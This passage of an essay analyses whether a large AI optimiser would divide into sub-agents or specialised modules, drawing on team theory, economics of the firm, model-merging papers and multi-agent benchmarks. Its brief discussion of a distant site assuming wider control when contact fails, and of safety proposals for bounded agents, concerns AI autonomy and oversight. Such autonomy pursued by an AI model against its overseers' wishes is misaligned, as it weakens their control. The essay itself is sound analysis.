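In Arrow's example, each manager has a supply of one resource and doesn't know how much the others have. Making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, so any excess a manager sends is wasted. Each resource also has a less valuable use of its own. Arrow proves that the best rule is for every manager to send all they have, up to a common ceiling.

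Suppose there are two managers, each with a supply that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units. A unit of the joint product is worth 1, and a unit of either resource is worth 0.3 in its own use. Arrow's formula then gives a ceiling of 4 units. The expected payoffs under different arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never make the joint product | 3.00 |
| Send everything to joint production | 3.33 |
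| Send up to 4 units, without communicating | 3.69 |
| Share all information first | 4.33 |

Sharing the information is worth 0.64 on average. If it costs more than that, the managers should act separately although they agree about everything.

A manager in this example is closer to a module than to a sub-agent, because it only applies the centre's rule to a number that the centre cannot see. A device on Mars could follow such a rule without having an objective, as a thermostat does. Delay is therefore a reason to let parts act on the spot, but a system that can write good rules in advance doesn't need to give them goals.

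Writing the rules may be the hard part. Radner showed that simple linear rules are enough for some problems with bell-shaped uncertainty and a quadratic cost. But *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that finding the best rules is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method works in every case. The centre would also have to foresee every kind of event. When a site may encounter thousands of unfamiliar situations, giving it an objective and letting it work out what to do can be easier. This is the best reason in team theory for using a sub-agent, and it becomes weaker as the centre gets better at planning ahead.

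### AI as a better centre

Hayek's planner was a group of people with limited attention. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI would remove much of the disadvantage of central control, because it can turn local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and can process far more of that data in one place.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run the cafés of a chain. No contract can cover every contingency, so the owner decides what to do when something unforeseen happens. Each party puts effort into the business before they divide the proceeds. A manager who owns a café has more incentive to make an effort, because they could earn something from it even if the partnership failed. Headquarters can make everyone's effort more valuable by running the cafés together.

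Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of effort, and let $\alpha$ be the share of that effort's value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each of them its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. Leaving out what is the same under both arrangements, a manager's incentive is proportional to $\lambda/6$ under central ownership and to $1/6 + \alpha/2$ under local ownership. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if

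$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

If a manager acting alone could obtain 20% of the value, it is enough for joint direction to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Local knowledge can reverse this result. If only the manager can hold the knowledge that makes a café productive, headquarters cannot run the café productively without that manager, and the joint payoff is higher when managers own their cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make such knowledge transferable by digitising records, learning skills from recordings of people at work, and finding patterns that nobody could list. Walmart's headquarters, for example, can use sales data to spot surplus stock that once only a local shopkeeper would have noticed. Once headquarters can acquire this knowledge, the condition for central ownership applies again.

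The other half of their argument concerns attention. With $N$ managers and a headquarters that can handle only $K$ of their assets, central ownership is certain to be better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With ten managers, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a capacity of two, joint direction has to make effort more than 6.2 times as valuable. If AI raises the capacity to ten, the threshold falls to 1.24 times.

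Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and report early signs of all three. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in staff and hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. In American retail, the four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger.

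The two company histories support the argument better than the figures on concentration, because a large chain can still let its managers make their own decisions. Hardly any of the evidence involves modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the trends may not continue. Some earlier research suggested the opposite. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms, and a 1998 study that found more information technology in firms with decentralised decision-making. Firms in fast-changing markets might simply have adopted both the technology and decentralised decision-making.

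The formulas don't apply directly to an AI and its sub-agents, because they depend on people needing a reason to make an effort. Parts that shared the optimiser's goal would make the same effort whoever had control. The idea that knowledge can move and the centre can use more of it does apply, but knowledge can also move from the centre to the parts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this could make local control feasible where it wasn't before, although they expect coordination to favour the centre when the parts depend strongly on each other. An AI could send a site a full copy of itself, which would know everything the centre knew when the copy was made.

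They also list conditions that would still favour local decisions. Some knowledge may resist codification, especially about rare cases with little data. Laws may prevent firms from pooling data or require a human to decide, and people may simply prefer a human judge or pilot. Periods of turbulence may reward quick local reactions. Even in an economy run entirely by AI, contracts would remain incomplete, so distributed agents might need the right to decide in unforeseen situations. Finally, links can be slow or unreliable. Trading firms put their machines close to the exchange, combat drones may have to respond within milliseconds, and rovers on Mars have to act on their own. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the round trip to Mars as 4.3 to 21 minutes, which is really about the time in one direction.)

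They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as transmission and processing speed up by orders of magnitude. An improvement that large is plausible for the amount of data a link can carry, but not for delay. An exchange with the other side of the world now takes 200 to 300 milliseconds, and at the speed of light it would still take about 130. The delay can therefore fall by about half, and no advance in AI will reduce it further. A large AI system on Earth could make most slow decisions centrally, but fast machinery and equipment on distant planets would still need some way to act without waiting.

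### Surviving local disasters

Distance also protects a system. One reader of the essay on subjective relativity pointed out that a supernova would destroy even a computer built around a star, but not colonies around other stars. If three distant sites each have an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three in that year is one in a million.

That figure is the same whether the sites hold three agents or one program with two backups, so critics of the splitting claim saw no need for separate agents here. Separate agents may not protect against a common cause of failure either, because exact copies would share any flaw in the original's software. A system could guard against this by running differently designed software at each site, and those programs could still be modules under one centre.

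Backups are less adequate when a site has to keep working during the emergency. Stored data cannot repair a power station, and a machine that only follows orders is useless once the orders stop. The surviving machines need enough ability and authority to take over, but they do not need to use either until they lose contact with the centre.

The difficulty is knowing when to use them. If Mars receives nothing from Earth for a day, Earth may have been destroyed or its transmitter may have failed. Waiting may leave no one in charge, but taking over while Earth is still working would leave two centres giving orders. The optimiser could reduce this risk by letting Mars run only its own site at first and take wider control after, say, a year of silence. Mars would then need to be able to act as an independent agent, even if it never had to.

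## Specialised data and specialised skill

A full copy of the central system sent to Mars would be a generalist. The stronger claim is that the system would split into specialists, each with its own data and tasks, because a specialist may do its job better or with fewer resources than a copy of the whole.

Software can acquire a speciality in three ways. Training can build it into the model's weights. The software can also draw on stored data, such as a customer database or an agent's notes on its past work. Or the model can read a specialised text before it starts. This text is usually an agent skill, which *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes as reusable procedural knowledge that an agent loads on demand.

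| What the part inherits | Copying it | Updating it | Merging it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Copy a large file and find a machine that can hold it | Train again | Train again, or do arithmetic on the weights and risk losing some skill |
| Stored data or memory | Send and store the records | Write a new record | Pool the records and settle any contradictions |
| Instructions in the context | Copy a short text | Edit the text | Join the texts, which makes the context longer |

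Weights are the hardest to merge because two networks that learned different things may have changed the same numbers. Instructions are the easiest to copy, but the model has to process them again with every use. According to *Skill Blocks* (2026), a skill written in one piece normally goes into every prompt, even when the request needs only one of the skill's procedures.

### Why people specialise

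Suppose ten people need ten skills between them, and each skill takes a year to learn. Training takes ten years in total if each person learns a different skill, and a hundred if everyone learns all ten. Ten programs would need ten years of training either way, because once one program has learned a skill, the others can copy its weights. Specialising would therefore save the programs almost no training time.

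The time it takes people to learn is a strong reason for them to divide work, though the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists limits how far people specialise. Learning time mostly disappears as a reason for software to specialise. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) illustrates the difference with self-driving vehicles, where developers can pool the experience of many vehicles and train centrally, which speeds up learning and spreads its cost.

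Other reasons to specialise remain. A model uses a long text less reliably than a short one, and a small model has limited room for skills. Training on one task can also worsen performance on another. Programs that learn in different places at the same time contain different information until somebody combines what they have learned.

### Training specialists and merging them

The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a difficult choice in training one model for several fields. Training on all the fields together requires reconciling updates that may compete, while training on them one after another may make the result depend on the order.

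Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, measured how much this lowers performance. They began with a model of three billion weights that already had some training in mathematics, coding and following instructions. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train a separate specialist in each field. For comparison, they trained one model on all three fields and also merged the specialists in several ways. The scores are percentages, averaged over two benchmarks in each field.

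| Arrangement | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Three specialists, each in its own field | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| One model trained on all three fields | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 |
| Specialists' changes added to the starting model | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 |
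| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Balanced distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

In distillation, a student model learns from the specialists. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that field works out how likely it would have been to write each token. For a token $v$, the training signal rests on the difference

$$\delta(v) = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(v).$$

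If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, their log probabilities differ by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to write that token.

The specialists clearly beat the model trained on everything. Plain distillation did no better, but Gao and colleagues found that disagreement between the teachers was probably not the main cause. Answers to instruction-following tasks are short, so these tasks made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens the student learned from. Once the researchers balanced these shares and gave more training to the fields that lagged, the student kept 83% of the specialists' gains. They tested only one small student, but much of the apparent conflict between skills seems to have come from bad scheduling, which a capable optimiser could presumably fix.

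Merging without more training is riskier. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a see-saw effect, in which improving a model in one field makes it worse in another. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), combining the changes that training had made to a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist produced a model that scored below the mathematics specialist on a competition test. A more careful method, which fits each layer of the network to the specialists' answers, produced a merged model that was more accurate on average than either specialist. Beating the specialists on that average is fairly easy, because it includes each one's results in the other's field.

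Learning one task can also help with another, which is called transfer. The table gives some evidence of slight transfer, since the model made by adding the specialists' changes together scored higher on code than the code specialist. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a much bigger gain. A student taught by four specialists averaged 58.77, about 14 points above the specialists, and beat each of them at its own task. But the method is for teaching a stronger model with weaker teachers, so the student's own strength may explain much of the lead.

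Several developers now train specialist models and then merge them into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilling the experts into a single model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same procedure with twelve specialists of 250 billion weights each. The accelerators could not hold all twelve at once, so the developers swapped them in one at a time from ordinary memory. Gao and colleagues explain that developers merge specialists because running many of them for real users often costs too much. An optimiser in the same position could use specialists while it was learning and one general model afterwards.

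### Specialists inside one network

A mixture-of-experts network gets some of the benefits of specialisation within a single model. Parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for input $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

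where $S(x)$ is the small set of experts that the router picked. With 64 experts and four in use, a token needs only a sixteenth of the computation that all of them would take. The machine still has to store all 64.

Experts can specialise without anyone assigning them subjects. *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests a program that predicts which experts a request needs, so that the system can leave out the rest. The system kept largely the same experts for two mathematical benchmarks, and largely the same experts for two coding benchmarks, but the mathematics and coding sets overlapped much less. In a team of agents, the coder used a distinct set of experts, while the analyst and the critic shared most of theirs.

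Despite the name, these experts are only modules, and the router can call a different set for the next token. A system can therefore have highly specialised parts without any sub-agents.

### Cheap specialists

A system can save computation by giving easy jobs to a small model. A specialised procedure can save even more. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) compares a specialist pipeline for building agents with two general coding agents, Cline and Roo. The pipeline used about 55,000 tokens for each agent it built, while the other two used more than a million. In another test, the pipeline made exactly the prescribed tool calls 57.7% of the time, against 48.6% for Cline and 38.1% for Roo.

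The general agents tended to stop once they had enough information, even when the procedure required more steps. This suggests the pipeline did better because it enforced the procedure rather than because it contained more subject knowledge, and a single program can enforce a procedure without creating agents.

A specialist can also lose its advantage as general models improve. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a 2026 paper on evaluating agents, includes a task on which general models have overtaken the specialist model, so the right choice is to ignore the specialist. An optimiser that kept improving its general model would have to keep checking whether its older specialists were still worth using.

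### One agent that loads its skills

If agents differ only in the text they are given, a single agent can read the text for each job in turn. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested this by replacing teams of agents with single agents. One team had separate agents to break up a mathematical problem, solve it and check the answer. Its replacement had all three roles as skills and did everything in one call to the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

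| Task | Team's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Writing code | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Questions that need several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% |

The coding result is weak evidence because the test checked only whether the code had valid syntax. The other two results favour a single agent, at least on tasks this short.

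*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) finds much the same on a wider range of tasks. One agent played every role in workflows designed for several, and usually did about as well. One exception was a question-answering workflow, where the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 while the cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. The single agent is cheaper because it doesn't have to process the same text again for every role. However, these costs are estimates that assume the agent can reuse all its earlier processing. When the researchers measured speed directly on an open model, it barely changed.

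Li also gives conditions under which a single agent can replace a team without changing its behaviour. The team's agents must be able to take turns, see the same history and use the same model. A team fails these conditions if its members have private information, opposed objectives or different abilities. It also fails if its members must produce independent samples, but a system can get those from separate calls to one model, as Meyerson and colleagues did in their voting procedure. A system therefore has little reason to use separate agents just because their instructions differ. Private data are a better reason, provided that the system has some reason not to share them.

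An agent with many skills can struggle to pick the right one. In Li's tests, accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills but only about 20% with 200. Similar skills were the main problem. The models made no mistakes with 20 distinct skills, but replacing these with ten pairs of similar ones lowered accuracy by 18 to 30%. Sorting the skills into groups improved accuracy. Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are old enough that the numbers may not apply to current systems.

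Agents may also fail to open a skill. In one test in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), an agent that saw only a skill's name and description never opened it in 75 attempts. The agent opened another version of the skill, which had a rewritten description, in 60 of 75 attempts.

The best argument for separate agents is that each can work without text that is relevant only to the others. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes agents whose prompts evolve as they work. Agents that searched only company filings or only the web developed prompts that were more exact about the mistakes to avoid in that job, while a generalist with all the tools kept accumulating unrelated rules in its prompt. A generalist could put those rules in separate files and open one at a time, but everything it opened during a long task would still take up space in its context.

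*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same skill packages on 64 long tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark. In one, the main agent read the instructions itself. In the other, it passed the job to a sub-agent, which read the instructions in a fresh context and returned only its result.

With the benchmark's own human-written packages, the single agent did at least as well as the sub-agents with every model. The sub-agents did better when the packages gave a procedure and specified the exact inputs and outputs. Small models gained the most. For the stronger models, using sub-agents reduced the longest context on more than 80% of the tasks but took many more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information it already had.

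The successful packages came from earlier successes on the same tasks, so somebody had already found a good way to divide the work, as with the Towers of Hanoi. These sub-agents were also temporary, each doing one job and returning its result. Their success is a reason to open a separate context for some jobs, but not to create parts with lasting memories and aims.

Telling agents to specialise may not improve their answers. When Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed the role descriptions from teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer in *Beyond Division of Labor*, the agents largely stopped dividing the work, but their first answers were no less accurate. Specialists that keep what they have learned may be more useful. In *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (2026), removing a pool of such specialists raised costs considerably on a set of science questions,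 because the program that designed the teams built larger, partly redundant teams instead.

### Many services or one general agent

In 2019, Drexler argued that advanced AI need not take the form of a single agent with broad goals. He expected a growing collection of services, each with its own task, that would eventually cover everything people wanted from AI. One of these services would develop new services. The collection as a whole would then improve AI, and no agent would need to rewrite itself. The services could produce agents, but those agents would not drive progress.

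Robin Hanson, an economist, took up the argument the same year in *How Lumpy AI Services?* He asked how many tasks belong together because they would be much less efficient to do separately. He compared this to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. A firm does better to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions, or what it can't easily write a contract for. Otherwise, Hanson argued, smaller units tend to be more efficient. He thought people who expected one giant AI were making a mistake similar to that of Marx and Engels, who had expected a few giant firms to take over the economy.

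The critics Hanson quotes thought the lumps would be large. Rohin Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured systems need less computation. But he expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one, since deep learning had usually worked best when one system learned a task from start to finish. Another objection was that if many services needed similar abilities, it would be more efficient to unify them.

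By 2023, proponents of modular AI had a simpler argument, based on the chatbots of the time. A chatbot that played illegal chess moves could beat any human if it passed the position to the chess program Stockfish. Proponents expected the first AGI to work like a company, with a manager program that gave each job to a specialised program. They accepted that skill in one field might transfer to another, but doubted that this would outweigh the efficiency of specialised programs.

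Later systems partly support both sides. DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2 each combine mathematics, coding and tool use in one model, as Shah's argument would suggest, but their developers built them by training separate specialists, which is closer to Drexler's picture of development. In a modest example of a service that builds services, Piriyakulkij and colleagues made their skill packages by having one AI system write instructions for other models, with a little human correction. As for the 2023 forecast, a chess program still has little in common with a legal adviser, so merging them has no obvious benefit, whereas two advisers that both need to read, reason and write can share a good deal. Hanson's question about lumps may therefore have different answers for different tasks.

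None of these forecasts was about a unified system that divides itself. Drexler argued that structured systems arise when developers combine components, rather than when a single system breaks into parts.

Some current proposals favour specialists for the sake of safety. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that developers build systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, because people could check and restrict such agents more easily. They accept that this gives less general capability for the same computation. Human overseers might well accept that loss. An optimiser that cared only about its goal would accept it only if it had its own reasons to keep its parts weak, such as doubts that they would serve that goal.

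*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) comes closer to the claim that a large system would split itself. It describes an agent that faces a hard problem, copies itself, gives the copies different subtasks and then recombines the results. It also reports that some reasoning models produce something like a debate between several points of view in a single chain of reasoning, which suggests that one agent can have some of the variety of a group.

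How easily an agent that had split into copies could recombine them depends on how the copies differ. If they differ only in the instructions they read, the agent could keep their answers and close their contexts. If they had gathered different records, it could pool the records. But if each copy had retrained its own weights, the agent would have to merge the weights, as developers now merge specialised models, and might lose some of what the copies had learned.

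## What coordination costs and how it limits division

Dividing work creates extra work beyond combining the results. Suppose an orchestrator has ten agents translate a 500-page manual. It first has to read enough of the manual to see which chapters depend on each other. It then has to send every agent the same glossary and style guide. If these take up 5,000 tokens, the agents read 50,000 tokens in total before they start translating.

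The job ends only when the slowest agent finishes. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of running late, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. The translations may also conflict, because two agents can choose different words for the same component. Somebody also has to check the pages. If checking a page takes a fifth as long as translating it, one checker can keep up with at most five of the ten agents.

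These kinds of overhead grow at different rates as the orchestrator adds agents. The amount of checking depends mostly on the length of the manual. The total context it sends is proportional to the number of agents. Conflicts can multiply much faster because they arise between pairs of agents.

### How links multiply

If all $n$ parts of a system talk to each other, they need

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

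links. Ten parts need 45 links, 100 parts need 4,950, and 1,000 parts need almost half a million. In a hierarchy, where every part except the one at the top reports to a single superior, there are only $n-1$ links, or 999 for 1,000 parts.

A hierarchy needs fewer links but creates bottlenecks. If 999 parts report directly to one centre, and the centre takes a second to process each report, one round of reports takes almost 17 minutes. Adding managers spreads this load, but messages then pass through more steps. With 1,000 workers in groups of ten and three levels of managers above them, a message between distant workers may pass through five managers. If each manager passes on 95% of the relevant detail it receives, about 77% reaches the other worker.

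Few systems need a link between every pair of parts. Parts that follow a fixed plan don't need to communicate until something unexpected happens, and parts working on a nearly decomposable problem need only a little information about each other. The formula for all pairs therefore gives an upper limit on the number of links, and a system will come closest to it when its parts have to keep adjusting to each other.

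### Work that has to wait its turn

Some work can't run in parallel however many agents are available. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who worked on mainframes at IBM, expressed the resulting limit in a formula now called Amdahl's law. In the notation that Industrial Logic, a software consultancy, uses to explain it, the speedup $S$ is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s},$$

where $p$ is the share of the work that can run in parallel and $s$ is the factor by which that share speeds up. If the parallel work divides evenly, $s$ is the number of parts.

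If 5 hours of a 100-hour job must run in sequence, ten sub-agents can finish it in 14.5 hours and a hundred in about 6. The job takes at least 5 hours however many sub-agents share it, so the speedup is never more than twentyfold.

The formula leaves out the time spent on coordination. If the centre has to spend six minutes on each part, one after another, the total time in hours is $5 + 95/n + 0.1n$. The total is lowest, at about 11 hours, with 31 parts. With a hundred parts it rises to about 16 hours, because each part beyond the 31st adds more coordination time than it saves in work.

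### Why one firm does not do everything

Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that workers move between departments of a firm because a manager orders it, although economists in the 1930s usually described prices as coordinating production. He explained this by the cost of using a market. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, and they can't specify in a long contract everything they will want later. Employment replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

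Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production. As a firm grows, organising each additional transaction may cost more, and the people in charge may make worse use of its resources. The firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Coase expected the costs of organising to rise when a firm's transactions are far apart or unlike each other, and when prices are likely to change. An AI system with a very large domain would have to manage activities that were far apart and unlike each other.

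An employer directs an employee within certain limits, whereas a sub-agent makes its own decisions within the limits of its autonomy. If detailed direction took too many resources, an optimiser could widen that autonomy and still keep final control. A firm that buys from an outside supplier, by contrast, has to deal with someone who has their own interests.

Coase also argued that prices can already coordinate specialised workers, so the need to coordinate them doesn't explain why firms exist. Similarly, an AI system's need for specialised parts doesn't show that one centre should direct them.

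### Where specialisation stops

How narrow each part's job should be is a separate question, which Becker and Murphy model in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994; first published 1992). They argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market does, contrary to Adam Smith's view that market size is the main limit.

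In their model, making a product requires a continuous range of tasks, and a team of $n$ identical workers divides the range equally. Each worker has time to become better at a narrower job, so output per worker rises with $n$, but so does the cost of coordination. In one version, net output per worker is

$$y = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta} - \lambda n^{\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology and $H$ is general knowledge, whose effect depends on $\gamma$. The exponent $\theta$ measures how strongly specialising raises output, while $\lambda$ and $\beta$ determine the cost of coordination. The best team size is the one at which the gain from a little more specialisation equals the additional cost of coordination:

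$$n^* = \left(\frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\beta \lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each part of an AI system with $n$ parts produces $100n^{0.3} - 2n$. The coordination term, $2n$, fits a system in which every part communicates with every other, because each part then has to maintain $n - 1$ links, a number almost proportional to $n$.

| Parts | Output per part before coordination | Coordination cost per part | Net output per part | Net output at half the coordination cost |
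|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 99 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| 48 | 319 | 96 | 223 | 271 |
| 129 | 430 | 258 | 172 | 301 |
| 200 | 490 | 400 | 90 | 290 |

Net output per part peaks at about 48 parts. With 200 parts, each produces less than a part working alone. If the coordination term is halved from $2n$ to $n$, the peak moves to about 129 parts. Each part then uses 129 units on coordination rather than 96, even though each link requires less.

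The peak also depends heavily on $\theta$. If $\theta$ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best number of parts at the original coordination cost would be only about six. Becker and Murphy derive the gain from the time people spend learning their own tasks. Software saves most of that time by copying, so $\theta$ may be much lower for an AI system than for a human team. If so, the system should divide its work less finely than people do, unless its coordination costs are also much lower.

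Becker and Murphy's examples fit this reasoning. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists. Some do specialise in diseases that take a great deal of knowledge to treat, such as cancer. Historians who studied only a few years could know more about them, but would have to coordinate with specialists in the years on either side. They do better to choose longer, more self-contained periods, much as a planner does better to divide a problem where few links cross the boundary.

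Even Smith's pin factory, the usual example of the gains from specialising, raises a difficulty for his view that the size of the market limits the division of labour. England had several pin factories, which could have merged to divide the work further. Becker and Murphy suggest that merging would have cost more than it gained, though they acknowledge that the factories may have made different pins or served separate local markets. The examples make coordination costs plausible as the main limit, but they don't measure those costs.

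In the model, specialisation also increases with general knowledge. Becker and Murphy report that at most about 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the time they wrote. This may not hold for AI, since a better general-purpose model can make a specialist unnecessary.

### What a shared goal removes

Some of the coordination costs in Becker and Murphy's model come from conflicting interests. Each member of a larger team receives a smaller share of its output, and so has more reason to shirk. Someone whose contribution is essential can also hold out for a larger share. Becker and Murphy say that affection within traditional families reduced these problems and made it easier to divide work. But they also mention honeybees, whose division of labour depends partly on how hard it is to tell each other where food is.

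Wei Dai (2019) argues in the online post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGIs could avoid most of the costs that come from conflicting values. Human companies stop growing because their coordination costs rise faster than their number of people. If all the workers in a company were AGIs that served its chief executive, or copies of one AGI, they could ask each other for information and expect honest answers. They wouldn't need to monitor each other for shirking, and much larger companies would become efficient. Wei Dai sees no reason, considering efficiency alone, why one AGI or its copies shouldn't control everything.

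Bostrom had made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence*, writing that an AI's modules, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Wei Dai that shared goals would not remove the cost of communication. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was less that he disagreed with the company's plan than that the plan was too large and complex to understand easily. The two kinds of cost occur together at almost every stage of a job:

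| Stage | Costs that a shared goal removes | Costs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the task | Bargaining over who gets which job | Finding a good division |
| Sending context | Withholding or distorting information | Sending and reading the information |
| Waiting | Delaying in order to get better terms | Slow links and late results |
| Reconciling conflicts | Disputes over who benefits | Work that doesn't fit together |
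| Checking results | Looking for shirking and fraud | Looking for honest mistakes |

If half the coordination term in the worked example came from conflicting aims, a shared goal would raise the best number of parts from 48 to 129. If nine tenths came from conflicting aims, it would raise the number to almost 1,300. Communication would still limit the number of parts in both cases, but the limit could be far above the size of a human team.

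Wei Dai thought conflicts of interest were a far bigger obstacle to coordination than communication was, and Shah eventually agreed that they mattered more. They relied on experience of human companies and writing about them, rather than on measurements that separated the two obstacles. Wei Dai remained somewhat uncertain because Robin Hanson had said, without listing the reasons, that agents with perfectly matched values could still coordinate badly.

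All of this assumes that the parts share a goal. If they don't, the system also faces a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a delegate with its own aims or information to act as the delegator wants.

### Larger systems with narrower parts

Lower coordination costs can increase both the size of a system and the number of parts inside it. In the worked example, 500 parts would form about ten teams at the original coordination cost. Halving that cost would merge them into about four teams, and each part would specialise more narrowly, covering about 1/129 of the tasks rather than 1/48.

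A team in this model need not have a single owner. Becker and Murphy count an independent supplier of car doors as part of the team that makes a General Motors car. Following Coase, whether the supplier and the manufacturer should merge depends on whether coordination costs less inside a firm or on the market. The telephone lowers both costs, because it makes it easier to manage a distant branch and to deal with an outside supplier. Coase noted that it would make firms smaller if it lowered the cost of using the market by more.

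A shared goal makes coordination easier within a system, which favours mergers. Separate AI systems that could easily make and enforce agreements might get many of the same benefits without merging. Wei Dai suggested that different AGIs might even merge their utility functions into one combined objective, which would leave little difference between a reliable agreement and a merger.

Some gains from merging come from removing a markup between firms. Suppose customers buy $12 - p$ units of a product at price $p$, and the only supplier of a necessary component can make it for 4 per unit. If the supplier and the only manufacturer each maximise their own profit, the supplier charges 8 for the component and the manufacturer charges 10 for the product. They sell 2 units and make a combined profit of 12. If they merge, they can set the product's price based on the component's actual cost of 4. They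 then charge 8, sell 4 units and make a profit of 16. Wei Dai gives this kind of gain as one reason for monopolies in different industries to merge.

Training may provide another reason not to split. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of a model. It can also use twice as much to train the model, which should make each copy more efficient. If prices stay the same, output therefore more than doubles. Two systems that each train their own model would give up some of this gain.

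None of these reasons for merging requires every decision to be made centrally. Wei Dai answered Shah's point about communication with Hanson's "divisions" model, in which each division runs like a separate company and a chief executive looks for occasional chances to coordinate them. A system organised this way could grow without giving every part the whole plan. The divisions would make many of their own decisions, so the model supports sub-agents as well as mergers.

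Shah objected that divisions of one firm don't face the same competition as separate companies. Wei Dai answered that the owner could keep separate accounts and close a division whose losses outweighed its benefits to the rest of the firm. Shah accepted the point, but said he had imagined each division as a monopoly in its area, so the firm would have nothing to replace one it closed. An AI system could run two rival divisions to compare them, although it would do some work twice.

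### How many researchers can work at once

Research is a demanding case because duplicated work adds almost nothing. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second identical research paper adds no knowledge. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) examines what this means for AI systems that automate research.

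Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of effective researchers always speeds up progress by a constant proportion. Trammell thinks this is implausible for very large numbers. No number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore adds a second input, parallelisation technology, meaning whatever allows researchers to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If $R$ is the amount of raw research input and $P$ is the amount that this technology can put to use, effective research input is

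$$E = \min(R, P).$$

The limit could appear suddenly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system has 100 AI researchers and could use up to 10,000. The number of researchers grows tenfold each year, but the number it can use only doubles. After two years it has 10,000 researchers and can use them all. After three years it has 100,000 but can use only 80,000, and from then on its effective research input doubles each year instead of growing tenfold.

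Trammell considers what happens once AI does all the research on AI, so that better algorithms provide more researchers, who find still better algorithms. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as effective research input, the standard prediction of explosive growth holds. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever.

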